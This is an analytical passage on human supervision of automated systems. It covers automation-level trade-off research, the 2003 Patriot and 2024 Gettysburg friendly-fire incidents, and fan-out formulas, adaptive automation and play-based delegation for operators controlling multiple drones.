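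Bainbridge quotes Sinaiko's 1972 observation that operators let the computer make most of the assignments when there was little to do, but overrode it much more often when they were busy. Designers therefore cannot assume that a heavy workload will make operators accept more advice, because operators may reject good advice when they have no time to check it.

### Combining the experiments

Individual experiments disagreed, and many had few participants. In 2014 Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments in a meta-analysis. They ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated, counting both higher levels and later stages as more automation. They then used Kendall's tau to measure how closely that order matched the order of the results.

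If there are no ties, tau is the share of pairs of conditions in the same order on both lists minus the share in the opposite order. Three levels of automation give three pairs. If performance rises with automation in two pairs and falls in one, tau is 2/3 − 1/3, or about 0.33. Tau is 1 if performance improves with every step up in automation and −1 if it gets worse with every step.

| Measure | Studies | Average tau as automation increases |
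|---|---|---|
| Main task while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Main task after the person takes over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Other tasks while the automation works | 8 | +0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Operators with more automation performed better in routine conditions but recovered worse when the automation failed. The researchers called this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. The workload result just missed statistical significance. Recovery worsened with more automation in five of the nine studies, showed practically no relationship to it in three and improved in one.

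To find where the loss appears, the researchers looked separately at six experiments that compared automated analysis of information with automated choice of action. In these, the correlation with recovery was −0.90. They concluded that people become much more vulnerable when the machine starts choosing for them, and recommended keeping people at least partly involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever it matters that they can take over. They also rejected the rule that a medium level of automation is best, because each increase seemed to add some risk.

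The boundary is plausible, and Rovira's result is consistent with it. But the figure of −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. Only two of the six experiments measured recovery, and Onnasch and Manzey, who also co-wrote the meta-analysis, had co-written both of those studies. Endsley and Kaber's experiment also suggests a different boundary, because recovery in it got worse when people stopped carrying out actions.

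Another limitation for designers is that tau measures how consistently performance falls as automation increases, but not by how much. An extra second of delay and a crash can produce the same ranking, so an airfield commander cannot use the meta-analysis to estimate how many more drones would get through after the software fails.

### The nuclear control room

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. But *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the lumberjack effect with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale control-room simulator. The crews followed realistic procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. More automation increased their situation awareness, and the study did not find the expected effects on workload or performance after a failure.

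This is a serious challenge because weapon crews resemble licensed operators more than they resemble students in a short experiment. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, had already described four studies that disillusioned them with models of this kind.

Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues, three of whom had worked on the meta-analysis, replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Their main argument was that the automation had never failed. The failure was a valve that did not close, while the computer that helped crews test the plant's pressure relief system kept working.

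On the icy patrol, that would be like an engine fault while the autopilot keeps the aircraft level. The operator would probably be glad of the help, and a better autopilot might make the emergency easier. If the autopilot itself disconnects, the operator has to take over the flying. Both sets of results could therefore be correct. Jamieson and Skraaning's experiment gives good reason to doubt that automation always makes operators worse at handling emergencies, but it provides little evidence about what happens when the automation itself goes wrong.

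Wickens and colleagues also criticised the measure of awareness, which tested how well operators knew which readings were important in a given state of the plant. Operators who take over need to know whether a valve is open or closed, and they can know that the valve matters without knowing this. An experienced operator could also have answered partly from general knowledge of the plant. The measure therefore gives little support to the finding that awareness rose.

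Their point about sample size is fair but less damaging. Each version of the test order had eight crews, which may have been too few to detect a difference in failure performance. They were also right that nobody could compare the gain with the loss without a measure of routine performance, but that omission doesn't explain why no loss appeared.

Jamieson and Skraaning also asked the crews to rate out-of-the-loop problems, and the ratings followed the pattern that the lumberjack effect predicts. The researchers gave these ratings little weight because measured performance had not declined. Measurements should normally count for more, since people can misjudge their own performance, but these crews were professionals describing work they knew well, and the test had never put them in the situation they were describing.

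In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered all five criticisms and kept their sceptical conclusion. In an exchange with Kaber, they argued more broadly that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so researchers cannot predict performance in a control room by extrapolating from simpler tasks. The study of air traffic controllers in the meta-analysis, by Metzger and Parasuraman, gives them some support because it found no relationship between automation and any of the outcomes.

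Onnasch and colleagues found that expertise did not change the pattern, but only three of their 18 studies used experts. The trade-off is therefore well supported for people with little experience who take over from failed automation in a simplified task, but it remains uncertain for trained crews in realistic conditions. Neither side has shown how such crews perform when a highly automated aid itself fails after working reliably for a long time.

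Researchers still describe the evidence differently. Johnson (2025) treats the trade-off as clearly established and uses it as a starting point for designing industrial systems. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) instead describes mixed findings from cars that steer and brake while the driver supervises. Some studies found that partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Some also found that drivers looked away from the road much more often.

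Newer decision aids that learn from examples could make both problems worse. Operators can tell when an autopilot disconnects, but a trained image classifier may give a wrong label with high confidence when a vehicle is unlike any in its training data. This violates Bainbridge's rule that automatic systems should fail obviously, and the operator has to notice the error as well as correct it. Experiments with older aids cannot show how often soldiers would catch such errors. To find out, a force buying such an aid would have to let its own crews use it through hours of correct answers, then insert unexpected errors and measure how many they catch.

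## Supervising an automatic weapon: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three people aboard the two aircraft. Both times the computer reported an enemy missile where there was none, and nobody stopped the engagement.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives the fullest account of the crews' side. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s and, after the shootdowns, led the Army's efforts to improve operators' vigilance. He has a stake in his diagnosis because he had drafted a paper on the dangers of automating air defence in 1992. But a specialist on the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in the war.

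### One weapon, two modes

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station for the crew. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries, and an Air Force authority above it gives permission to fire. The battery's two modes divide the work as follows.

| Function | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting and tracking an object | Radar and computer | Radar and computer |
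| Classifying it | Computer; the crew adds outside information | Computer; the crew adds outside information |
| Deciding to engage | Operator must authorise it | Computer engages unless the operator halts it |
| Launching and guiding the missile | System | System |
| Calling off a missile in flight | Operator | Operator |

The modes differ only in who decides to fire. In both, the computer has already chosen the symbol that the crew sees on the screen.

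Hawley's main criticism of automatic mode is that it is nearly all-or-nothing, and operators have few points at which they can influence how the computer conducts an engagement. Engineers adapted its logic from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s designed to intercept the first missiles of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot operates at much lower altitudes, where objects are harder to tell apart and many are friendly aircraft.

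When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. They switched it on in the 1991 Gulf War, against Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles, because these engagements are too fast and complex for a person to control step by step. Hawley accepts that reason, but he objects that the Army then trusted automatic mode more while giving crews less training and assigning less experienced people to them. There had already been anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. Cutting training also went against Bainbridge's warning about highly automated systems.

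### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British Board of Inquiry, the pilot had just begun to descend from about 18,000 feet when a Patriot missile hit the aircraft.

The battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles aimed at ground troops. The computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, and the symbol on the screen showed it coming straight at them. The computer's criteria covered the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide, and a jet starting its descent also met them. The Board thought the criteria should have been much narrower, to match the missiles Iraq was known to have.

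The obvious way for the crew to check was identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which sends a radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado did not reply. Its IFF had a fault, most likely in the power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning of this kind of failure. The battery could interrogate aircraft only in an encrypted mode, because nobody had loaded the codes for the simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used. The Board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although a power failure might have disabled the simpler mode too.

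The lack of a reply was also one of the computer's criteria for classifying a target as a hostile missile, so a crew that took it as confirmation was counting the same evidence twice.

The crew had about a minute to decide, longer than the 15 seconds that Cummings and colleagues gave for a Patriot operator's veto. The Board thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But Patriot crews trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they practised on generic threats more than on spotting false alarms. This battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the airspace around them.

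Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had misidentified the Tornado while following its self-defence rules. The Ministry of Defence says the crew launched the missile, whereas Hawley blames reliance on automatic mode for both shootdowns. The difference may not matter much for the Tornado, because the rules let the crew fire based on the computer's classification, and the crew had almost no other information.

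### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted an additional check before any launch. They left the computers in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so Patriot could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. This in effect added an approval step, but it relied on a control that was already used to prepare for firing.

On 2 April two F/A-18s were flying back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk* when Patriot reported a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, he only wanted to prepare. He expected to make one more decision before a launch, but the batteries below him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. He either did not know they were in that mode or forgot in the rush.

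Accounts differ on what the Patriot system had detected. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, based on a summary by US Central Command, a battery mistook the jet for a missile and the coordination centre then labelled the jet's path a missile track. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that two batteries reported an incoming missile, and that the summary gave no reason for the mistake. Hawley writes that radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. In his account, the Patriot missile switched on its own seeker as it approached the ballistic missile's expected position, and detected the F/A-18.

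Hawley's version is more complete, and it suggests a different remedy, since better software for telling jets from missiles would not help much if the computer was tracking a target that did not exist. It also makes the agreement between two batteries less reassuring, because the same interference could have misled both. Crews had some reason for doubt by then. A television reporter travelling with a Patriot unit, quoted in another article in the AI Incident Database, said operators were seeing spurious ballistic missiles and wondering whether they were real.

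An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not calling off the missile after launch, because it believed he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley considers this hindsight, and his argument is stronger. Before the missile reached its target, the director would have had to realise that he had launched it unintentionally and then work out that the target was false.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

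The Defense Science Board (2005) counted nine Patriot engagements of enemy ballistic missiles during the 30 days of the campaign, against some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. When friendly aircraft outnumber hostile missiles so heavily, even an accurate computer can raise mostly false alarms. This is the base-rate problem. If there are *H* hostile missiles and *N* friendly flights, and the computer raises an alarm for a share *d* of the missiles and a share *f* of the flights, the share of alarms that are real is:

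H · d / (H · d + N · f)

Suppose the computer detects all nine missiles and misclassifies 0.1% of friendly flights, an invented error rate that would be impressive for most machines. It would raise 41 false alarms and nine real ones, so only 18% of its alarms would be real.

| Share of friendly flights misclassified | False alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 410 | 9 | 2% |
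| 0.1% | 41 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.01% | 4.1 | 9 | 69% |
| 0.001% | 0.41 | 9 | 96% |

For half the alarms to be real, the computer would have to misclassify no more than one friendly flight in about 4,600.

The count of nine is a little low for this purpose. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that Patriot crews did not fire at another six Iraqi missiles because of where they were going to land. Counting all 15 raises the share of real alarms to 27%. But the number of false alarms may also be too low, because a flight could pass several of the 60 or so Patriot batteries, and the Defense Science Board put the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions. The calculation also leaves out false tracks caused by interference, which do not depend on the number of flights.

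Patriot's actual engagements were much more accurate than the invented alarms. Nine of the eleven were against real missiles, and two losses in 41,000 flights amount to one in 20,500. A crew that had watched the system perform this well would have found it easy to trust.

The Tornado set off an alarm for an anti-radiation missile, and alarms of that kind were even less likely to be real. Central Command's list of the weapons Iraq had launched at coalition forces and Kuwait, as reported in Arms Control Today, includes ballistic missiles, rockets and a cruise missile, but no anti-radiation missiles. If the list is complete, every anti-radiation missile alarm in the war was false.

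Even with 41 false alarms for every nine real ones, firing at every alarm does less expected harm than ignoring them all if a missed missile does more than about 4.6 times as much harm as shooting down a friendly aircraft. A ballistic missile landing among troops might well do that much harm, especially since the coalition feared chemical warheads. But the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could also have kept watching for part of the minute they had before firing. Knowing that most alarms of this type were likely to be false would have given them a good reason to wait. Instead, they had learned to fire early, a habit suited to the heavy missile attacks that Patriot's operating methods were intended for, when most alarms would be real.

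### Software, training and missing links

Investigators blamed several things at once, and the same explanation does not always fit both losses.

| Explanation | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Classification software | Broad criteria fitted a descending jet | Computer reported a ballistic missile, probably because of interference |
| Faulty IFF | A reply would have prevented the engagement | Less relevant if the track was not the jet |
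| Missing links to other units | Battery had only a relayed radio link to headquarters | Headquarters was in contact but accepted the false track |
| Training and trust | Crew had learned to engage early | Director did not know, or forgot, what his order would do |

The failed IFF is the factor most likely to have been decisive in the Tornado shootdown, because the Board was sure that an encrypted reply would have prevented the engagement and was less sure about the other factors. The Tornado's fault was part of a wider weakness. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted IFF mode performed very poorly throughout the campaign, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the money and resolve to fix it.

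The missing links were also a wider problem. The Defense Science Board wrote that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. Planners, however, tended to assume that Patriot, warships and radar aircraft routinely shared information.

Hawley puts more weight on training and commanders' attitudes. The Army had told crews to trust the system without question, and its own board of inquiry later criticised their training for teaching rote drills instead of critical thinking. This explains both losses better than any technical fault. The charge of automation bias is less fair to the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, because they had received hardly any evidence against the computer's answer. Better training might have taught them to wait, but they would still have had no link to headquarters.

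### More control for the operator

The quickest change came after the F/A-18 was lost, when the Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved each engagement. Hawley points out that there is often too little time to ask permission before a ballistic missile lands, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. Iraq launched no more missiles for Patriot to intercept. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

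To address the fault in the Tornado, the British commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended an IFF check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure. The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, but called for safe corridors for returning aircraft and more oversight and control by operators, supported by new software, displays and training.

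Hawley reports that the Army added oversight of engagement decisions and began teaching crews that the system can be wrong and how to query its classifications. But it did not make training much longer, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became proficient. In tests of new Patriot software, mistakes like those of 2003 kept occurring when events departed from the script.

In 2004 the general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that reliable supervision of a complex automatic system may be too much to expect of anyone. In his view, an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice, even if the operators have the authority to intervene. He would still keep automatic mode for mass missile attacks, because people who insist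 on checking each engagement could be overwhelmed.

The Defense Science Board's recommendation can withstand this criticism if "more control" means giving operators information and time they did not have. A second approval button alone would not have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot crew would have pressed it.

### The *Gettysburg* and the F-15s over Kuwait

A person did approve the firing in the best-documented recent case. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* was defending a carrier group in the Red Sea against drones and cruise missiles from Yemen's Houthi movement. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) recounts that the ship fired two missiles at Navy F/A-18s within about a minute. One missile destroyed a jet after its crew ejected, and the other passed just behind its target.

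The Navy's investigators found that the ship had mistaken the jets for cruise missiles. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes their findings at length. The ship's IFF had been failing intermittently, and the sailors on watch did not know it was not working. The data link that shares positions between ships and aircraft had repeatedly dropped out. The crew had also reduced their main radar's coverage to let a helicopter land, and the radar aircraft overhead was also having problems.

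Much of this resembles the Tornado's loss, including friendly aircraft coming home, identification equipment that failed without the operators' knowledge and weak links to other units. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that investigators also criticised the crew for relying too much on information from the ship's technology. But the commanding officer himself decided to shoot, and the investigators blamed him most. They found that he had poor situation awareness and that his team could not help him regain it. In 2003, an automatic mode fired on the F/A-18 before anyone could intervene. This case shows that an officer who must approve every shot can also fire on a friendly aircraft when the information on the screens is wrong.

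U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists the causes as too little joint training, poor cohesion in the group and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that sailors did not challenge a wrong decision firmly enough. The *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group. These causes are a fair explanation of why nobody caught the mistake, but they do not include equipment. The Navy also spent more than $55 million correcting its warships' combat system, and an officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet.

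Another loss, over Kuwait in March 2026, may have had little to do with automated air defence. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) initially attributed the loss of three American F-15Es, during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, to Kuwaiti air defences. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* then relayed a Wall Street Journal report, which it could not confirm, that a Kuwaiti fighter had shot them down. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* says it was unclear whether the F-15Es had their IFF on, and quotes a former pilot who thought an F-15E would be hard to mistake for an Iranian aircraft. If a fighter pilot did fire, the explanation will have to cover what the pilot saw and what controllers said, and may not involve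 a ground battery's software.

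## One operator, several aircraft: changing the allocation during a mission

A Patriot crew supervises a single weapon system, but someone who controls several drones also has to decide which one to look at next while the others continue unwatched. In *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) noted that each Predator or smaller Shadow drone needed a crew of two, and that the US military wanted to reverse this ratio so that one person could control many aircraft.

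### How many drones can one person control?

Fan-out is the number of vehicles one operator can control effectively at once. The usual estimate uses two quantities. Neglect time, which Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, treat as the measure of a robot's autonomy, is how long the operator can ignore a vehicle before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to bring it back to that level. The formula is:

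fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a drone can search a strip of forest for 180 seconds before it needs a new instruction, and the operator takes 30 seconds to check its pictures and give one. While that drone searches, the operator has time to deal with six others, so fan-out is 180/30 + 1, or seven. Each drone takes up 30 seconds of every 210, a seventh of the operator's time.

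The interaction is hard to time directly because an observer cannot see when an operator starts thinking about a particular drone. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood instead measure how many robots a person can run and how long each robot stays active, and calculate the interaction effort from those.

The formula assumes that the vehicles are identical and work independently, that they need help one at a time, and that the operator notices at once and switches between them without delay. It also assumes that the operator never needs a break, since seven drones at 30 seconds each fill all 210 seconds. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) cite several studies in which performance dropped significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. Five drones would keep the operator in the example busy 71% of the time, so a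 cautious planner would assign no more than four.

Cummings and Mitchell also add waiting time to the formula. A drone that needs help may have to wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator has not noticed the problem. The formula becomes:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each drone in the example waits 30 seconds for attention, fan-out drops from seven to four. Cummings and Mitchell describe the result as an upper limit, not a prediction of how many vehicles a particular person will manage.

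The second formula shows why better autonomy may reduce the number of operators needed by less than a planner expects. Suppose new software doubles the neglect time to 360 seconds. If the wait stays at 30 seconds, fan-out rises from four to seven. But an operator who deals with each drone less often may also take longer to notice that one is in trouble. If the average wait grows to 90 seconds, fan-out falls back to 360/120 + 1 = 4.

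Averages also don't show the longest waits. If all seven drones in the first example find a vehicle at the same time, the last one waits three minutes while the operator deals with the other six. That delay matters little for a drone searching an empty forest, but one following a moving vehicle may lose it.

### Where the time goes

Cummings and Mitchell tested the effect of waiting with twelve people, most of whom had military training or flying experience. Each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. Three participants had a plain table of times and targets, three had a graphical timeline, and three had a timeline with recommendations. For the remaining three, the computer armed and fired the weapons itself unless they vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Everyone flew an easier mission with seven changes of plan and a harder one with thirteen.

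In the harder mission, including the measured waits lowered the estimated fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the type of support. The drop was smallest with the veto arrangement. Operators who received recommendations and spent too long perfecting the schedule could not effectively control their four drones.

Most of the waiting came from problems operators had apparently not noticed. A drone might circle over a target with its weapon unfired, or fly into a danger area, while the operator did nothing. Such lapses made up 63% of waiting time in the easier mission and 72% in the harder one. This suggests that designers would gain more from helping operators notice problems than from making the controls quicker. But Cummings and Mitchell inferred the lapses from inactivity at the controls, so their figures would also include time when an operator had seen the problem and was thinking about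 it. Only three people used each type of support, so the percentages are rough.

Cummings, Bruni and colleagues compared simulations by different research groups. They divided drone control into three nested loops. The innermost keeps the aircraft flying steadily, the next navigates, and the outermost manages the mission, including sensors and targets. If an inner loop fails, the outer ones fail too, so an operator who has to fly by hand has little attention left for anything else. In every study the computer handled the innermost loop, but the studies differed in how they divided the work in the other two.

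| Simulated vehicles | Navigation | Mission management | Most vehicles per operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small drones without extra aids | Person | Person | 1 |
| Small drones with an autopilot | Computer, with approval | Person | 2 |
| Drones in the experiments by Ruff and colleagues | Computer, with approval or a veto | Computer, with approval | 4 |
| Drones attacking air defences | Computer, with approval | Computer offers options or proposes one for approval | 5 |
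| Munitions that search a wide area | Computer alone | Computer, with approval or a veto | 8 |
| Tomahawk missiles | Computer alone | Computer, with approval | 12 |

Cummings, Bruni and colleagues associate the jump to between eight and twelve vehicles per operator with letting the computer act unless a person vetoes it. Their own ratings suggest that relieving operators of navigation may explain the jump instead. The Tomahawk operators controlled the most vehicles and did no navigation, but they still approved decisions about the mission. If navigation explains the jump, a force could give each operator more aircraft and still require a person to approve targets.

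The comparison can't settle this, because the researchers assigned the levels of automation afterwards and the missions differed greatly. A missile, for example, flies one way at high speed and leaves little time to intervene. In most of the studies, experts judged whether the operator was coping. When researchers instead scored the drones attacking air defences on measures including fuel use, delays and missed targets, an operator did best with two to four drones and much worse with more than about five.

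### Letting the allocation change

Fan-out depends on how much attention each aircraft needs, which can change within minutes. An operator who comfortably runs six drones over empty forest may be overwhelmed when three of them find vehicles. One remedy is to give the computer more of the work at busy times and return it to the operator afterwards.

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, propose changing the allocation during a mission to avoid the over-reliance, loss of skill and reduced awareness that come with a fixed one. Automation is adaptive if the system makes the change, as when a drone control station takes over route planning because messages are piling up, and adaptable if the operator does, for example by pressing a button to hand over route planning.

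An adaptive system needs a trigger. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, list five kinds:

- an event in the mission, such as an attack that switches on all of an aircraft's defences;
- a drop in the operator's measured performance;
- a physiological sign that the operator is overloaded;
- a model that predicts when the operator will need help;
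- a combination of these.

Mission events are the easiest trigger to explain to a crew and to rehearse, but designers have to foresee them, and they occur whether or not the operator is coping. A trigger based on measured performance depends on how the operator is actually doing, but the operator has to do badly before help arrives. A physiological sign might come earlier, though the system then has to infer what the operator can handle from signals that may have other causes, such as heat or fear.

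Adaptable automation avoids this guesswork because operators decide when they need help. But asking for help gives them another task when they are busiest. As a compromise, the system can propose a change and the operator can accept or refuse it.

Either type can leave the operator with a wrong idea of who is doing what. Suppose a control station takes over route planning for four drones during a burst of radio messages. The operator misses the announcement and draws a detour round a village for one drone, but the software has already planned another route and sends the drone over the village. This is an automation surprise, in which the machine does something the operator did not expect. Ten minutes later the station returns route planning to the operator, who assumes that the software is still keeping the drones apart. This mistaken belief about which functions the machine is performing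 is called mode confusion.

By 1994, critics had objected that adaptive automation could be unpredictable. Freedy, Weltman and colleagues (2007), in *Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness and Reduction of Workload*, accept that if a system adapts without the user's approval or knowledge, the harm from unpredictability may outweigh the benefit of the help. But leaving the choice to people does not remove the danger. In the F/A-18 shootdown, the Patriot director was mistaken about a mode that people had chosen.

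### Help for operators who miss things

Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser tested an adaptive system on sixteen people aged 18 to 28. In each five-minute mission, the participant supervised one drone and one ground vehicle and had four jobs:

- identify 20 targets that the drone found, with six seconds for each;
- deal with seven stops by the ground vehicle, some of them caused by obstacles;
- listen for a personal call sign among 20 radio messages and answer questions about the situation;
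- press a key whenever an icon on the map changed position.

The icons tested participants' awareness. In an earlier experiment with the same simulation, participants noticed only 35% of the moves while working with the drone, and 13% when a move coincided with a flashing signal from the ground vehicle. An operator whom a commander relies on to report enemy movements would often miss them under these conditions.

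The main experiment compared three arrangements. In the manual one, participants did everything themselves. In the static one, software took over target identification halfway through every mission. In the adaptive one, the software took over only if the system found that the participant had noticed fewer than half of the first four icon moves. A spoken and written message announced the change, and the software stayed on until the end of the mission. Each participant flew twelve missions, with easy and difficult versions of the radio task.

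| Result in the second half of the mission | Manual | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon moves noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |

Participants also rated their overall workload from 0 to 100. The average was 42.5 in the manual arrangement, 32.5 in the static one and 23.8 in the adaptive one. All the differences between arrangements were statistically significant except the one between static and adaptive on the questions.

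The experiment is good evidence that taking over one demanding job helps a person with the others, but much weaker evidence for the benefit of adapting that help to the individual. The software took over in all the difficult adaptive missions and all but four of the easy ones, so 60 of the 64 adaptive missions had the same help at the same moment as in the static arrangement. Parasuraman and colleagues attribute the advantage over the static arrangement to giving help only to those who need it, but four missions can hardly account for a gain of 15 percentage points, so something else probably contributed. A better test would set the threshold so that about half the participants received help, and compare them with others who received the same amount of help at random.

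The trigger was also coarse. Someone who notices half of all icon moves on average will notice fewer than two out of four about 31% of the time, and would then get help by chance.

A working control station would also need a rule for withdrawing the help, which the experiment did not include. If the station used the same 50% threshold to give and withdraw help, an operator who notices 23% of changes alone and 58% with help could gain and lose it repeatedly throughout a patrol, which would be likely to cause mode confusion. A designer can reduce the switching by withdrawing help only after a long quiet period, or by asking the operator first.

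### Calling a play

Miller and Parasuraman proposed in 2007 that people should direct automation much as a supervisor directs a subordinate. The operator and the machine share a set of named plans, called plays, as a sports team does. The operator can call a play and leave the details to the machine, or specify as many details as the situation requires.

An operator might tell three drones to search a river bank and let the software choose the routes, heights and order. If a radar is on the far side, the operator can add that no drone may cross the river. If one bridge matters most, the operator can choose which drone goes there and when. The operator therefore changes the allocation with each instruction, and the system does not have to estimate how busy the operator is.

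Freedy and colleagues designed such an interface for the US Army, with templates for reconnaissance, surveillance and finding roadside bombs. The operator had to fill in some details and could either fill in the rest or leave them to the software. The operator could also choose how closely to watch the vehicles, either keeping to a general overview or opening the details of one machine.

A play can raise fan-out by lengthening neglect time, because it gives the vehicles their next steps in advance, and by letting one instruction cover several vehicles. If the three drones on the river bank need a single 30-second instruction every 210 seconds, the operator spends about a seventh of the time on all three together, rather than a seventh on each.

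The advantage disappears when no play fits. If the drones find a crowd of refugees on the bank, the operator may have to abandon the plan and direct each drone separately, just when the situation is hardest to understand. Freedy and colleagues also warned that delegation could increase workload or make switching between tasks slow. They thought an earlier experiment with a robot game of capture the flag had only partly validated the idea, which still needed tests in realistic scenarios.

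The US Air Force Research Laboratory built plays into IMPACT, an experimental control station that let one person direct a dozen simulated air, ground and sea vehicles defending a base. The operator could call a play, such as inspecting a point on the map, by mouse, touch or voice. The software then proposed a vehicle and a route, which the operator could accept or change. In the laboratory's first evaluation, published in 2017, participants performed better with IMPACT than with a more basic version of the station. That is encouraging, but because the evaluation compared two whole stations, it does not show how much of the gain came from the plays rather than the other aids.

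The term now also covers arrangements that give the person less say than in IMPACT, where the operator chose the play. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, includes "play delegation" in an eight-level scale for uncrewed boats and other vehicles. At this level the person sets goals and constraints, the software picks the play, and the person has a limited time to veto it.

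van Tuijn and colleagues showed two naval experts one interface in which the software proposed tasks and another in which it pursued goals by itself. Neither was better throughout a scenario that became steadily more urgent, so the researchers combined them and consulted two more experts. In the combined design, software collects and interprets the information. It carries out routine manoeuvres, such as keeping boats apart, without asking, but treats actions that could escalate a conflict differently. The crew can lock these actions to "human-approved" before the mission, so that nobody can switch them to autonomous during it.

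The lock is a sensible protection against mode confusion, which the study lists among the risks of its design, but the label on the lock could cause the same problem. Under the study's definition, the system carries out a "human-approved" action after a person approves it or after a visible countdown expires. In the second case, the person has only a veto. An officer who trusts the label might turn to another boat, believing that nothing will happen until they return. For a weapon, a designer should call the countdown arrangement a veto and keep the word "approved" for actions that wait indefinitely for a person's approval.

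### One commander and a hundred vehicles

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) used plays in field exercises for its OFFSET programme, which tested swarms of small drones and ground vehicles in mock towns. In the final exercise, in late 2021, a single commander wearing a virtual-reality headset directed more than 100 vehicles. The commander chose plays for groups of vehicles, while the software assigned the individual machines and planned their routes.

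Julie Adams and colleagues at Oregon State University estimated the commanders' workload from body-worn sensors. The estimate often crossed the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time, and the commanders completed their missions. This need not contradict the simulations in which people struggled with five drones, because the commander did not interact with each of the 100 vehicles separately, as the fan-out formula assumes. If 100 vehicles work in five groups, and each group needs one instruction at a time, the commander has five things to supervise.

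The few minutes of overload matter more than the average workload. They are likely to come when several groups need decisions at the same time, and in a real attack those may be decisions about whom to shoot. An exercise without live weapons can show that one person can keep a swarm moving through a town, but it provides little evidence about how well that person would check its targets.

The US Air Force plans to give a similar job to pilots in flight. Its Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets that will accompany crewed fighters. The first two designs, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, began flight tests in August and October 2025. The fighter pilot is supposed to assign tasks, such as searching an area ahead or moving to one side of the formation. The uncrewed jet plans its route, operates its own engine and control surfaces, and keeps clear of other aircraft. The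 Air Force has said that a person will decide whether to use a weapon. In another test in 2025, an F-22 pilot directed an older General Atomics drone with a tablet in the cockpit.

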